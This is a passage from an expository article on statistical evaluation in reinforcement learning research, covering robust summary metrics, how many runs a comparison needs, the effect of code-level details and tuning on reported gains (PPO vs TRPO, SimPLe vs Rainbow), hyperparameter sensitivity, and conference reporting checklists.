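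The advice against using a bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs was about a single task, so this does not contradict it. Agarwal and colleagues also found single-game intervals unreliable, often even with 30 runs. Errors on 26 games partly cancel, however, and the intervals for overall scores were good from about ten runs per game, though too narrow with three.

The second recommendation is to replace the median with the interquartile mean, or IQM. To compute it, researchers pool the scores from all runs and games, drop the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. For example, the eight normalised scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 4.5 have a mean of 1.0, which suggests human-level play, although six of them are below that. The median is 0.5. The IQM is the average of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, or 0.55.

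Agarwal and colleagues also propose the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, usually 1.0. A score above the target counts as a shortfall of zero. A lower gap is better, and the eight scores have a gap of 0.44. The table shows how each summary changes when some of the scores change.

| Summary | Original scores | 4.5 becomes 9.0 | Three lowest become 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
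| Mean | 1.00 | 1.56 | 0.93 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| IQM | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Optimality gap | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

One very high score largely determines the mean, and the median doesn't reflect three complete failures. The IQM avoids both problems here, and it is much steadier than the median because it averages the middle half of the scores instead of using only the midpoint. Going from 3 to 100 runs changed SPR's expected IQM by 0.006 and its expected median by 0.05.

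Any single summary leaves something out, so Agarwal and colleagues also recommend a performance profile, a curve showing the share of all runs that scored above each possible level. For the eight scores, the curve is at 50% at a level of 0.5 and at 12.5% at a level of 1.0. If one method's curve is above another's everywhere, that method is better by any of these summaries. More often, the curves cross. On the full Atari benchmark, for example, the algorithm IQN seemed better than Rainbow at reaching scores of at least twice the human level, but worse at reaching lower ones.

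The last of their measures, the probability of improvement, is the chance that a run of one method beats a run of another on a randomly chosen task. If method A scores 3, 5 and 9 on a task and method B scores 2, 4 and 6, A wins six of the nine possible pairings, or 67%. The overall figure is the average across tasks. It measures how dependable an improvement is but not how big, since a win by one point counts as much as a win by a thousand.

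With these tools, Agarwal and colleagues went back to results on three other benchmarks:

- **Atari, full length.** M-IQN's authors had claimed a better median than Rainbow's, and researchers regarded C51 as much better than DQN. In both cases the intervals overlapped heavily (for DQN, in a version with a newer optimiser).
- **DeepMind Control Suite.** On six simulated-robot tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on.
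- **Procgen.** On 16 games with randomly generated levels, several claimed improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the older method on a random game. For UCB-DrAC against PLR, the figure was 40–50%.

These findings weaken the claims but do not show that the methods are equal. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the methods is clear, so Agarwal and colleagues advise computing an interval for the difference itself. SPR's lead over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs but became significant with more runs.

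For this reason they reject significance tests, which reduce the evidence to a yes or no, whereas Colas and colleagues recommend a test. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because a 95% interval for a difference excludes zero in much the same cases where a test with α at 5% is significant. The interval also shows how large the difference might be.

### Can researchers afford to rank algorithms?

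Agarwal and colleagues hoped to get more information from a few runs. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, doubt that this can produce a reliable ranking. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of fourteen small environments, such as balancing a pole and finding a way through a grid. That made over 37 million training runs, enough to treat the averages as the true values. They then drew 1,000 smaller experiments at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm and environment, and counted how often the 95% intervals missed the true values.

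The result depended on how much weight each environment had in the overall score. With equal weights, the choice of environments can decide the winner. Suppose algorithm A scores 1.0 on a maze and 0.2 on a pole-balancing task, while B scores 0.5 and 0.6. A leads with an average of 0.60 to B's 0.55, but adding a second pole-balancing task with similar scores would put B ahead.

Adversarial weighting removes this advantage by treating the choice of weights as a game. One player picks an algorithm, or a mixture of algorithms, to maximise the score, and the other picks weights to minimise it. In the example, the second player puts 44% of the weight on the maze and 56% on the pole, and both algorithms then score about 0.56, so A's lead came entirely from the weights. Jordan and colleagues also expressed each score relative to the other algorithms' scores, and in the full game the second player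 chooses the reference algorithms too.

Bootstrap intervals became reliable at about 10 runs per pair with full adversarial weighting, 50 with uniform weighting, and 100 when the adversary controlled only the environments. (In one passage, Jordan and colleagues put the uniform figure above 100.) The intervals under full adversarial weighting contained the true values because they were very wide, and they overlapped too much to separate the algorithms. Even with 100 runs, the average interval was 0.18 wide, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more.

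Agarwal and colleagues had found ten runs sufficient, but they checked only whether the interval for one algorithm contained its true score. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to contain the true scores at the same time, and their reference scores were themselves uncertain. A team needs this stricter condition to publish a full ranking, but not to compare one new method with one baseline.

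Jordan and colleagues also chose the mean over the IQM, arguing that anyone who wants an algorithm that works reliably should count its worst results. If one algorithm scores 1.0 in 80 runs out of 100 and 0 in the other 20, and a second scores 0.95 every time, the IQM ranks the first higher, at 1.0 against 0.95, because it drops the lowest 25 runs. The mean ranks the second higher, at 0.95 against 0.80.

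Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, found rare catastrophic runs of DQN in nearly every environment they tried. Some agents flew off into space in a simulated moon landing, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately in a task set beside one. Patterson and colleagues consider the IQM most useful across a collection of environments like Atari, where trivial and nearly impossible games distort an average. They warn that it can hide an algorithm's shortcomings in a single environment. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the optimality gap or a performance profile alongside the IQM, since both include the bad runs.

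Ranking algorithms reliably takes a lot of computation even in small environments, and it is infeasible in large ones. If five runs per game on the full Atari benchmark take more than 1,000 processor days, 100 runs per game would take more than 20,000, or about 55 years on one processor. Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers should soften their claims about which algorithm is best and rely more on "scientific testing", their term for controlled experiments on how an algorithm works.

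In their own example, which concerns exploration, Jordan and colleagues built a grid of four rooms with two goals, one ten steps from the start and worth 5 points, the other 17 steps away and worth 10. One method gives the agent a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and the other starts each episode in a place the agent has rarely visited. They asked whether each method improved the policy everywhere or only along the agent's usual route, and measured how far the agent's results from every square fell short of the best possible, whereas a benchmark would compare the returns. Both methods improved the policy over a larger area, especially the one that changed the starting place. In a related experiment, a very large bonus made the agent almost ignore the goals until the bonus had worn off. A benchmark run with a single bonus size would have shown only that the method did well or badly.

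These experiments used 100 runs per condition, which was practical because the grid was tiny. For large environments, Jordan and colleagues suggest studying questions that need only a single run. A team could pause one training run, try each exploration method briefly from that point, and compare what the agent learns. Such an experiment shows what happens at one point in one run, and other runs may differ.

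They also surveyed the reinforcement-learning papers at the NeurIPS 2022 conference. Of 144 papers that were not mainly theoretical, 131 (91%) compared the performance of methods and 51 (35%) included an experiment on how an algorithm works.

### When a few runs are enough

The power formula also shows that a few runs are enough to rank two methods when the difference between them is large. For a difference of two standard deviations, it gives four runs per method, and Colas and colleagues' simulations show that five runs detect such a difference in about 77% of cases. Larger differences need fewer runs. When Henderson and colleagues compared a small and a large network for PPO on Hopper, the gap was about 20 standard deviations, so five runs of each were plenty.

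Jordan and colleagues' results agree with this. They needed far fewer runs to rank three algorithms with well-separated scores than to rank the three best, whose scores were close. Their figure of 1,000 runs applies when the leading algorithms are nearly equal, in which case a user loses little by choosing the second best. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) likewise recommends a power calculation and adds that ten seeds are enough when the effect is large compared with the noise.

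Averaging over many tasks makes it possible to detect smaller differences with fewer runs per task. If a new method is half a standard deviation better on every one of 26 games, detecting the difference on a single game takes 63 runs per method. The noise in the overall average shrinks with the total number of runs, so those 63 runs can be spread over all the games, at about three per game. Three is optimistic because real improvements vary from game to game, and the result would support a conclusion about the average of those games, not about any individual game.

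Faster simulators also make more runs practical. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) moved a set of robot-safety tasks onto graphics processors and trained up to 200 times faster than on comparable older benchmarks. They measured how their intervals narrowed as they added runs, saw that the improvement slowed after five, and settled on ten. The standard error formula predicts this slowdown, since going from five runs to ten narrows an interval by about 30%, and adding another five narrows it by only 18%. The slowdown does not show whether ten runs are enough to distinguish two particular methods. Ten is also within the range of 5 to 20 runs that researchers who control fluids and other physical systems typically report, according to Botteghi, Tomasetto and Manzoni (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Partial Differential Equations*.

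A few runs cannot show that an algorithm is dependable. On one task, Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN runs failed badly. At that rate, ten runs have about a 60% chance of including no failures, in which case the results will overstate both the algorithm's average performance and its consistency. A team needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Extra runs also can't show why two methods differ. If a paper had presented one of PPO's two network sizes as a new method, a statistical test would still have confirmed the very large gap between them.

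## How much of a reported gain comes from tuning and code?

A new method usually comes with new code, and researchers often tune it more carefully than the baseline. If the new method scores higher, the cause may be the new idea, some other difference in the code, or better settings. Researchers have to vary the idea, the code and the settings separately to tell these causes apart.

### PPO against TRPO

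PPO appeared in 2017 as a refinement of TRPO. TRPO limits how far each update may change the policy, but enforcing that limit takes a lot of computation. PPO replaces it with clipping, which needs less computation. For each recorded action, the program divides the new policy's probability of choosing it by the old policy's. Once training has pushed this ratio out of a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, pushing it further does not increase the objective that training maximizes. PPO scored higher than TRPO, and researchers widely credited clipping for the improvement.

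Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, read OpenAI's standard PPO code and found nine features that the PPO paper barely described or left out. They studied four of them in detail:

- **Value clipping.** PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict future reward. The code discourages its predictions from moving far in one update.
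- **Reward scaling.** The code divides each reward by a running estimate of how much returns vary.
- **Initialization.** The networks start from a special kind of random weights, with a different scale for each layer.
- **Learning-rate schedule.** On some tasks, the updates get smaller as training goes on.

The other five features are reward clipping, observation normalisation, observation clipping, gradient clipping, and tanh activations in the networks. None of the nine depends on PPO's central idea, so a programmer could add most of them to TRPO with little change.

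The team first trained PPO on Walker2d and Humanoid with all 16 on-off combinations of the four features. For each combination, they tried a range of learning rates with five seeds and kept the best rate. PPO reached its highest scores only with reward scaling, the special initialization and the learning-rate schedule, but it did not need value clipping.

They then tested new combinations of algorithm and features, including PPO without the extra features and TRPO with them. The table gives average returns, each from at least 80 trained agents.

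| Task | TRPO | TRPO with features | PPO without features | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

Standard PPO is usually compared with plain TRPO, which lacks PPO's code-level optimizations. In that comparison, PPO leads by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When neither algorithm has the optimizations, PPO's lead shrinks to 99 points on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid, and it trails by 56 on Walker2d.

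The features' share of the original gap depends on which algorithm they are added to. On Walker2d they add 557 points to PPO and 259 to TRPO. The average is 408 points, or 81% of the gap. The same calculation gives 84% on Hopper and 131% on Humanoid, where TRPO with the features scores higher than PPO.

Tuning was again unequal in the Humanoid comparison. Engstrom and colleagues searched over combinations of features for TRPO and gave it a schedule for its limit on policy change, while PPO kept OpenAI's standard features. Some of TRPO's 224-point lead may come from this wider search.

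They also trained PPO with the features but without clipping. It scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, and they concluded that PPO doesn't need clipping to perform well. The figures support this on Humanoid and roughly on Hopper. On Walker2d, removing clipping lowered the score by 425 points, even though the version without clipping benefited from a search over feature combinations.

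PPO's clipping limits policy changes less than its description suggests. At the start of each round of updates, the new and old policies are identical, so every probability ratio between them is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step. A large step can push ratios outside the permitted range, and the measured ratios regularly exceeded it. The supposedly minor extra features in the code also affected how far the policy moved, which PPO's designers meant clipping to control. Without these features, the change per update grew during training, whereas with them it peaked about halfway through and then fell.

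### Fifty choices in one program

Four features and two algorithms are a small sample of the decisions in a modern program. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues built one program with more than 50 such decisions and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. On-policy methods, such as PPO, learn from data that the current policy just collected.

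The team sorted the 50 choices into eight related groups. In each experiment, they drew random values for one group and for the learning rate, and kept the rest close to PPO's defaults. They varied related choices together because testing one at a time can mislead. The best learning rate, for example, may depend on how much data goes into each update. They didn't randomize all 50 at once because at least one bad value usually stops the agent from learning. They judged each value by the 95th percentile score of the agents trained with it, which is roughly what a user would get by trying 20 random combinations and keeping the best.

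Papers rarely mention how the policy is initialised, but it was one of the most important choices. Agents learned faster if their first actions were small and hardly depended on what the robot observed. Using smaller starting weights in the policy network's last layer achieved most of this and raised the score on Humanoid by 66%. Normalising the observations was crucial on every robot except Hopper. Normalising the value network's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. Value clipping, one of OpenAI's nine features, lowered scores at every threshold.

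The same study is also the best evidence that the core algorithm matters. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested six rules for updating the policy in the same program. PPO's rule did best on four of the five robots and was among the best on the fifth, HalfCheetah. The two rules that did not limit how far the new policy could move from the old one did worst. The other settings were close to PPO's defaults, which may have helped PPO, and TRPO was not in the comparison. Both studies are consistent with the view that limiting policy change is valuable but that PPO's way of doing it is not much better than TRPO's.

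### SimPLe and Rainbow

Tuning alone can create or remove a lead, as a dispute over Atari showed. *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh et al., 2019) introduced SimPLe, which learns to predict a game's next screens and rewards and then practises on those predictions. It learned the 26 games of Atari 100k from about 100,000 real interactions each, plus 15.2 million simulated ones. The main baseline was Rainbow, an improved DQN that learns by replaying stored experience. On more than half of the games, Rainbow needed at least twice as many interactions to reach SimPLe's score.

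Kaiser and colleagues spent considerable time on their Rainbow and described it as "highly tuned". But they tuned it to do well after a million interactions, ten times as many as the comparison allowed.

van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, had a theoretical reason to doubt SimPLe's lead. If a program has a perfect model of a game and practises only from situations it has already met, the model gives it nothing that it couldn't get by replaying its memories. An imperfect model should do no better. They made three changes to Rainbow:

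- It trained after every interaction instead of every fourth.
- It started learning after 1,600 interactions instead of 20,000, which would have been a fifth of the whole experiment.
- It used the rewards from the next 20 steps to judge an action, instead of the next three.

The new Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions and was about 25% ahead at 100,000. It scored higher than SimPLe on 17 of the 26 games. Van Hasselt and colleagues had not tuned it exhaustively and expected others could improve it.

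Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, argued that SimPLe's advantage came from the number of training updates per real interaction. Standard Rainbow makes one update every four interactions. Kielak's version made eight updates per interaction, and it and SimPLe each won 13 games. On Freeway, where SimPLe had reported its biggest advantage, Kielak's Rainbow scored 25.0, SimPLe 16.7 and the original tuned baseline 0.1. SimPLe took more than three weeks to train, while Kielak's Rainbow took less than a day.

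EBU, another modification of DQN, also lost much of its lead. It had beaten standard DQN on 20 of 25 games, but it beat a DQN that made one update per interaction on only 14. These experiments show that the original baselines were too weak, but they don't prove that extra updates were the only reason the stronger baselines did better, because Kielak also changed the exploration schedule and other settings, and van Hasselt and colleagues changed how Rainbow used rewards.

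In a later version of their paper, Kaiser and colleagues accepted that a well-tuned Rainbow performed about as well as SimPLe. They pointed out that van Hasselt and colleagues had compared their Rainbow with SimPLe's scores from the first preprint. Against SimPLe's improved scores, that Rainbow won 13 of 26 games instead of 17. Castro's 2025 summary, that proper tuning made Rainbow significantly stronger than SimPLe, therefore holds only for the preprint's scores. The two tuned Rainbows became baselines themselves and appear as DER and OTR in Agarwal and colleagues' case study.

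### Settings that do not carry over

Rainbow's original settings were designed for 50 million interactions and did badly at 100,000. By Castro's account, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found in 2024 that the choice of settings and the length of training can both change how algorithms rank. A setting that works well in one game may also work poorly in another.

Researchers can also inherit a setting without choosing it. In Atari games with several lives, a training episode can end when the player loses one life or only when the game is over. Castro found that this choice can have a large effect on DQN's scores. Ending the episode after one lost life is off by default in the popular libraries Dopamine and Gymnasium, but on by default in CleanRL and Stable Baselines3.

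*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) varied up to 11 hyperparameters of PPO, DQN and SAC on a range of small games and simulated robots. Almost all of them mattered. A bad choice lowered the median score by at least 20% in 113 of 126 cases. One or two hyperparameters usually had most of the influence on a task, but which ones varied by task. For PPO, the learning rate mattered most on Acrobot, a two-part arm that has to swing itself up, and the clipping range mattered most on a pendulum. Many researchers tune only two or three hyperparameters, so they can easily miss the one that matters most.

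Tuning can also pick settings that work well only on the seeds used for tuning. On Acrobot, Eimer and colleagues used an automatic tuning program called DEHB to choose PPO's settings with one seed. The average score (lower is better) was 71 on that seed and 341 on new ones. With random search, it was 78 on the tuning seed and 137 on new ones. Using three tuning seeds narrowed the gap for random search (88 and 99) but not for DEHB (76 and 381).

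Reporting scores from the seeds used for tuning therefore favours whichever method was tuned more. As with Agarwal and colleagues' dummy setting, picking the best of several noisy results raises a score even if the settings make no difference, and the boost grows with the number tried. If a team tries 16 such settings of its own method and four of the baseline, with one run each, the new method will seem about 0.7 standard deviations better on average, although the two are equal. Rerunning the chosen settings with new seeds removes this bias. If the settings do make a difference, however, the method with 16 tries will probably have better ones, and new seeds won't remove that advantage.

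IDAAC, a leading method on the Procgen games, got its published settings from 810 tuning runs. With a budget of 64 runs, DEHB found settings for the same method that ranked slightly better on average over three games. A new method compared with IDAAC's published scores is therefore measured against a heavily tuned baseline, while one compared with an old algorithm at its default settings may be measured against a baseline that was not tuned at all.

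### Measuring dependence on tuning

The number of settings has grown as well. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, counted 3 hyperparameters in the classic Q-learning algorithm of 1989, 16 in DQN and 25 in Rainbow, without counting the design of the networks. They proposed a measure of how much an algorithm's score depends on tuning it separately for each task:

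$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\max_{h}\Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_{h}\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\Gamma(e,h)$$

E is the set of tasks, h is a complete choice of hyperparameters, and Γ(e, h) is the average score on task e with those hyperparameters. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the 5th percentile of all results on the task and 1 is the 95th. The first term is the average score when each task has its own best hyperparameters. The second is the best average score across all tasks with a single choice of hyperparameters.

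Suppose an algorithm has three possible settings and two tasks, with these invented scores:

| Setting | Hopper | Walker2d | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

A team that tunes separately for each task uses setting A on Hopper and setting B on Walker2d, and reports an average score of 0.95. The best single setting for both tasks is C, which averages 0.70. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.25. A user who can't tune for each new task should expect a score closer to 0.70.

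Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO and six variants that normalise some of the numbers inside it, a technique that many researchers believed made tuning easier. For each algorithm, they tried five values of each of four hyperparameters, or 625 combinations, and trained every combination 200 times on each of five simulated robots, for a total of over 4.3 million runs.

No variant clearly raised the tuned score while lowering the sensitivity. The three variants that normalised the advantage, PPO's estimate of how much better an action was than the policy's average, raised both. In two of them, the sensitivity rose by more than the tuned score. Since the best single-setting score equals the tuned score minus the sensitivity, these two would have scored below plain PPO if every algorithm had to use one setting on all five robots. Reporting only tuned scores would have made both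 look like improvements.

The paper also measures how many hyperparameters need tuning, which sensitivity does not show. This second measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality, is the smallest number of hyperparameters that a user must tune separately for each task to get at least 95% of the fully tuned score. If full tuning gives 0.95 and tuning only the learning rate gives 0.92, the dimensionality is 1, because 0.92 is above the threshold of about 0.90. For some variants of PPO, tuning three of the four hyperparameters was nearly as good as tuning all of them, while others kept improving with each additional hyperparameter tuned. The ranking of the variants could change with the number of hyperparameters tuned.

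Both measures depend on the tasks and the values tested. Adding easy tasks on which every setting works makes an algorithm look less sensitive, and a coarse search can miss a narrow range of good values. Leaving out any one of the five robots changed the figures, but the variants' positions relative to plain PPO mostly stayed the same.

### What would make a comparison fair?

Implementation details still matter, though it is a mistake to credit clipping with gains that came from reward scaling. The features in OpenAI's code added more than 500 points to PPO on Walker2d, and someone who needs a robot to walk benefits whatever the source of the gain. The better starting weights that Andrychowicz and colleagues found are a real discovery, useful because they can improve other algorithms too. Even if PPO only equalled TRPO when both had the same features, it would still be simpler and need less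 computation per update.

Tuning is legitimate too. An engineer with a single machine to control has good reason to look for the best settings for it, and the tuned score is the relevant one if the search is practical. But a paper should report the resources the search used along with the result. On Atari 100k, for example, each setting tried during tuning uses another two hours of play per game, so a team that tries 64 settings uses 128 hours of play on a game to find an agent that learns in two. This may not matter much in a simulator, but on a physical robot it could cancel the advantage of a method designed to learn from little data.

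Eimer and colleagues propose giving the new method and the baselines the same tuning budget, choosing settings on one group of seeds, and reporting scores on another. Researchers who take a baseline's settings from an earlier paper should say how those settings were found, and tune the baseline again if nobody knows. They still have to judge whether equal budgets are fair, because 50 tries cover three hyperparameters much more thoroughly than they cover 20. Patterson and colleagues also advise checking whether the best value is at the edge of the range tested, since a better one may lie outside it.

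Another proposal is to require each algorithm to use one hyperparameter setting for all tasks. A 2024 benchmark by Patterson and others ranks algorithms by their scores under this rule, which are the second term in the sensitivity formula. This rewards algorithms that work without much adjustment, but it penalises those meant for users who can tune them for each task. It also doesn't show how much such tuning would help, so Adkins and colleagues recommend reporting both the tuned score and the sensitivity.

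A stricter approach is to make claims only about what Patterson and colleagues call a fully specified algorithm, which is an algorithm with a value for every hyperparameter. They compare it to a subspecies of rat, whose members differ but have more in common than the species as a whole. "PPO" without its settings covers both the version that did well on Hopper in Henderson and colleagues' experiment and the one with a larger network that failed almost completely. To make a claim about PPO in general, researchers can include an automatic tuning procedure in the specification and count its runs as part of training.

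Specifying the hyperparameters does not determine which features the code includes. The simplest safeguard is to start from the baseline's code and change only the part under study. Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues (2024) made this easier in *Open RL Benchmark* by publishing nearly 25,000 training runs, with the settings, software versions and exact command for each. To demonstrate, they took the code behind existing PPO runs and replaced only the method of computing the value network's targets. Over 15 tasks, with three new runs on each, the modified version did worse on Atari games and about equally well on simulated robots and other control tasks. Because the rest of the code was the same, they could attribute the difference on Atari to that change.

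## What do the reporting standards require, and do researchers follow them?

Researchers can start from a baseline's own code only if its authors have published it. Pineau and her collaborators reviewed code sharing and other reporting habits in 50 reinforcement-learning papers from three leading conferences of 2018. About 55% of the papers linked to code. About 90% listed all the hyperparameters for the new method, but only 60% did so for the baselines, so readers more often lacked the settings they needed to rebuild the baselines. About 20% explained how the authors had chosen the hyperparameters, and about 5%, or two or three papers, used a significance test.

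Pineau presented these figures in her December 2018 NeurIPS lecture and proposed a checklist for authors. By May 2019, NeurIPS had made a revised version mandatory.

### The NeurIPS programme of 2019

Authors had to complete the checklist when they submitted a paper and again with the final version, answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each item. In their report on the programme, Pineau and colleagues reprint the full list. For a paper with experiments, it includes:

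- the range of hyperparameters considered, the method of choosing among them, and the values behind each result
- the exact number of evaluation runs
- an average and a measure of variation, with clearly defined error bars
- an explanation of any data the authors left out
- a link to the source code and everything it depends on

In reinforcement learning, "evaluation runs" can mean separate training runs or test episodes of a single trained policy. A team could train one Hopper policy, test it in 100 episodes and truthfully report 100 evaluation runs without measuring how much performance varies between training runs.

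The second part of the programme was a code policy. NeurIPS expected code from every accepted paper that presented experiments with a new algorithm, but it did not enforce this. Authors could leave out confidential data and commercial software. They could also submit a new implementation instead of the code that produced their results. This was a large concession, because implementations of the same reinforcement learning algorithm can score very differently.

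The third part was a challenge in which volunteers, many of them students in a graduate course, tried to reproduce the findings of accepted papers. Participants from 73 institutions signed up to work on 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted. NeurIPS reviewers assessed 84 of the resulting reports, and the journal *ReScience* published a small selection.

### Later checklists

The current NeurIPS checklist has 16 questions. Reviewers see the answers, and the conference publishes them with the paper. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, and the instructions in the *paper information checklist* include the example that error bars "would be too computationally expensive". NeurIPS (2026) does not count the checklist's pages towards the length limit.

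The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) adopted a longer checklist, which *Improving Reproducibility in AI Research* (Gundersen, Helmert and Hoos, 2024) prints in full. Authors have to report how many settings they tried before the final experiments and how much effort they spent on tuning, and confirm that they have not left out unsuccessful experiments without saying so. Like NeurIPS, JAIR can accept an article that doesn't meet every item, provided readers can see why.

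Under its reviewer instructions (RLC, 2025), the Reinforcement Learning Conference assigns each paper a technical reviewer, who looks only for errors and does not comment on novelty or importance. Authors list their contributions on a cover page, and the reviewer checks whether the evidence supports each one. A major error is one that undermines a claim, such as calling a method significantly better based on five-seed learning curves whose shaded regions overlap.

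| | NeurIPS checklist, 2019 | JAIR checklist | RLC reviewer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | Exact number of evaluation runs | Number of algorithm runs behind each result | A missing number of seeds is an error |
| Spread | Defined error bars, average and variation | Variation, confidence or other distributional information | Using a standard deviation as a confidence interval is an error |
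| Tuning | Range, method of choice, final values | Also the number of settings tried and the effort spent | Tuning only the new method is an error |
| Statistical tests | No item | Appropriate tests where there is noise | "Significantly better" needs a statistical justification |
| Code | Link to code | Public code with a licence | Not among the listed errors |

A NeurIPS author can satisfy the tuning item by reporting that the new method had 100 tuning trials and the baseline had one, but an RLC reviewer should treat that comparison as misleading. RLC does not, however, set a minimum number of runs, since one seed "could be enough to support the right claim". For example, a single run can show that an algorithm can solve a maze, but not that it usually does.

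RLC also tells reviewers not to object that a paper has too few environments, or that its method falls short of the state of the art, unless the authors claimed otherwise. Authors need to justify using even the interquartile mean, because it leaves out the best and worst runs.

### Bias towards one's own method

Patterson and colleagues published the fullest guide to these questions in a 2024 journal article, which RLC recommends to reviewers. They consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and warn that even 30 can be too few if runs occasionally fail badly.

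They also ask researchers to decide whether they are describing an average or individual runs. The width of a confidence interval for the average shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate, but the width of a tolerance interval, which estimates the range that contains, say, 90% of all runs, does not. Someone who will train one robot once needs a tolerance interval. Patterson and colleagues generally advise against reporting standard errors, which act like confidence intervals with a low confidence level, and think it is better to choose the level deliberately. With five runs, a band of one standard error on each side of the average is only about a 63% confidence interval.

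Patterson and colleagues warn mainly that experimenters can bias a comparison toward their own method. A team that has spent months on its method knows how to make it work and has chosen tasks that suit it, but has not put the same care into the baselines. They suggest testing on tasks where the baseline's inventors reported good results, because those inventors will have tuned it there. A team can also handicap its own method, for instance with a smaller network, so that if the method still wins, unequal attention is a less likely explanation. They also recommend that researchers write down what they expect before an experiment and include runs that diverge when reporting results.

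Patterson and colleagues repeated a comparison from the 2018 paper that introduced SAC, in which SAC beat DDPG on the simulated runner HalfCheetah. They used 30 runs instead of the original five. When they followed the paper's description, SAC's average was lower than published. A likely reason is that several examples in the published code began training with 10,000 random actions, which the paper did not mention. When they added this phase, SAC's average closely matched the original.

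The spread was still wider than in the original paper. The match improved when Patterson and colleagues kept only the best five of their 30 seeds, but this is weak evidence that the original team selected seeds, because the shaded areas ran from the lowest run to the highest, and that range tends to grow with the number of runs. For normally distributed scores, it is on average about 75% wider with 30 runs than with five.

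The result for the baseline, DDPG, matters more. With better settings and a different kind of exploration noise, DDPG did much better than the SAC paper had reported. When neither method had the random phase, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably ahead. The software that may have been used for the original DDPG runs also had a possible bug that could end episodes incorrectly. Readers could not have discovered any of this from the SAC paper alone, but the published code allowed them to investigate.

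### One results paragraph, written twice

Suppose a team has invented a method called StepWise. Many papers would report it like this (all the numbers are invented):

> StepWise significantly outperforms PPO and sets a new state of the art on Hopper (a return of 3,150 against 2,300) and Walker2d (3,900 against 2,700). We use standard hyperparameters for PPO. Shaded areas show variation over five seeds.

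A version that meets the standards is longer and claims less:

> We trained StepWise and PPO on Hopper-v5 and Walker2d-v5 for one million steps per run. The two programs differ only in the update rule. For each method and robot, we tried 30 settings with three seeds each, chose the setting with the best average, and used it to train 20 runs with new seeds. A run's score is its average undiscounted return over 100 test episodes after training. On Walker2d, StepWise averaged 3,700 and PPO 3,050, a difference of 650 (95% confidence interval 270 to 1,030). On Hopper, the averages were 2,900 and 2,640, a difference of 260 (−60 to 580), so we cannot say which method is better. The standard deviation between runs was about 600 on Walker2d and 500 on Hopper. The Hopper results include one StepWise run that learned only to stand still. The appendix lists the settings we tried and chose, the software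 versions and the hardware. We have published the code, the seeds and every run's score.

StepWise's averages fell because the new seeds removed the benefit of lucky runs, and PPO's rose because the team tuned it. The team dropped the "state of the art" claim because comparing two methods on two robots can't establish it. Readers can also now work out that the comparison took 360 tuning runs and 80 final ones.

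The second version still leaves out the uncertainty from tuning. With three seeds per setting, the team may not have found the best setting for either method, and the narrow final intervals do not reflect this. Patterson and colleagues propose reusing the tuning runs to estimate this uncertainty. A program draws a bootstrap sample of each setting's scores, picks the setting with the best average, and repeats this many times. The spread of the winning averages shows how much the tuned score depends on luck in tuning. They suggest about ten seeds per setting, since three would be too few.

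### Shared code and shared runs

Much of this work is the same for every team, so researchers can share it. Libraries such as CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 provide tested implementations of common baselines. The Open RL Benchmark collects records of training runs from a dozen libraries. Huang and colleagues put the total training time at 72,000 hours, or about three hours per run. Each record includes the learning curve, internal measurements such as the size of policy updates, and the temperature of the graphics processor.

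A user who enters a CleanRL run's identifier gets the commands to install the right software versions, download the code and start training with the original seed. Another command draws comparison plots with the intervals that Agarwal and colleagues recommend. The StepWise team could use the recorded PPO runs to check its own PPO implementation before starting.

Huang and colleagues hope that researchers will use recorded baselines instead of rerunning them. Patterson and colleagues list the reuse of other people's code or data as a common error, unless the source is trustworthy and the results represent the baseline well. These positions are compatible when a team changes one part of the recorded code and keeps the task and settings, as Huang and colleagues did in their test with PPO. Recorded scores are a poor substitute for rerunning the baseline when the new method has had more tuning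 than the baseline, or when the task's version has since changed.

Shared records also need maintenance. Huang and colleagues note that researchers often abandon their code after publication, and that reinforcement learning libraries differ in how they evaluate agents and name metrics.

### How well do researchers comply?

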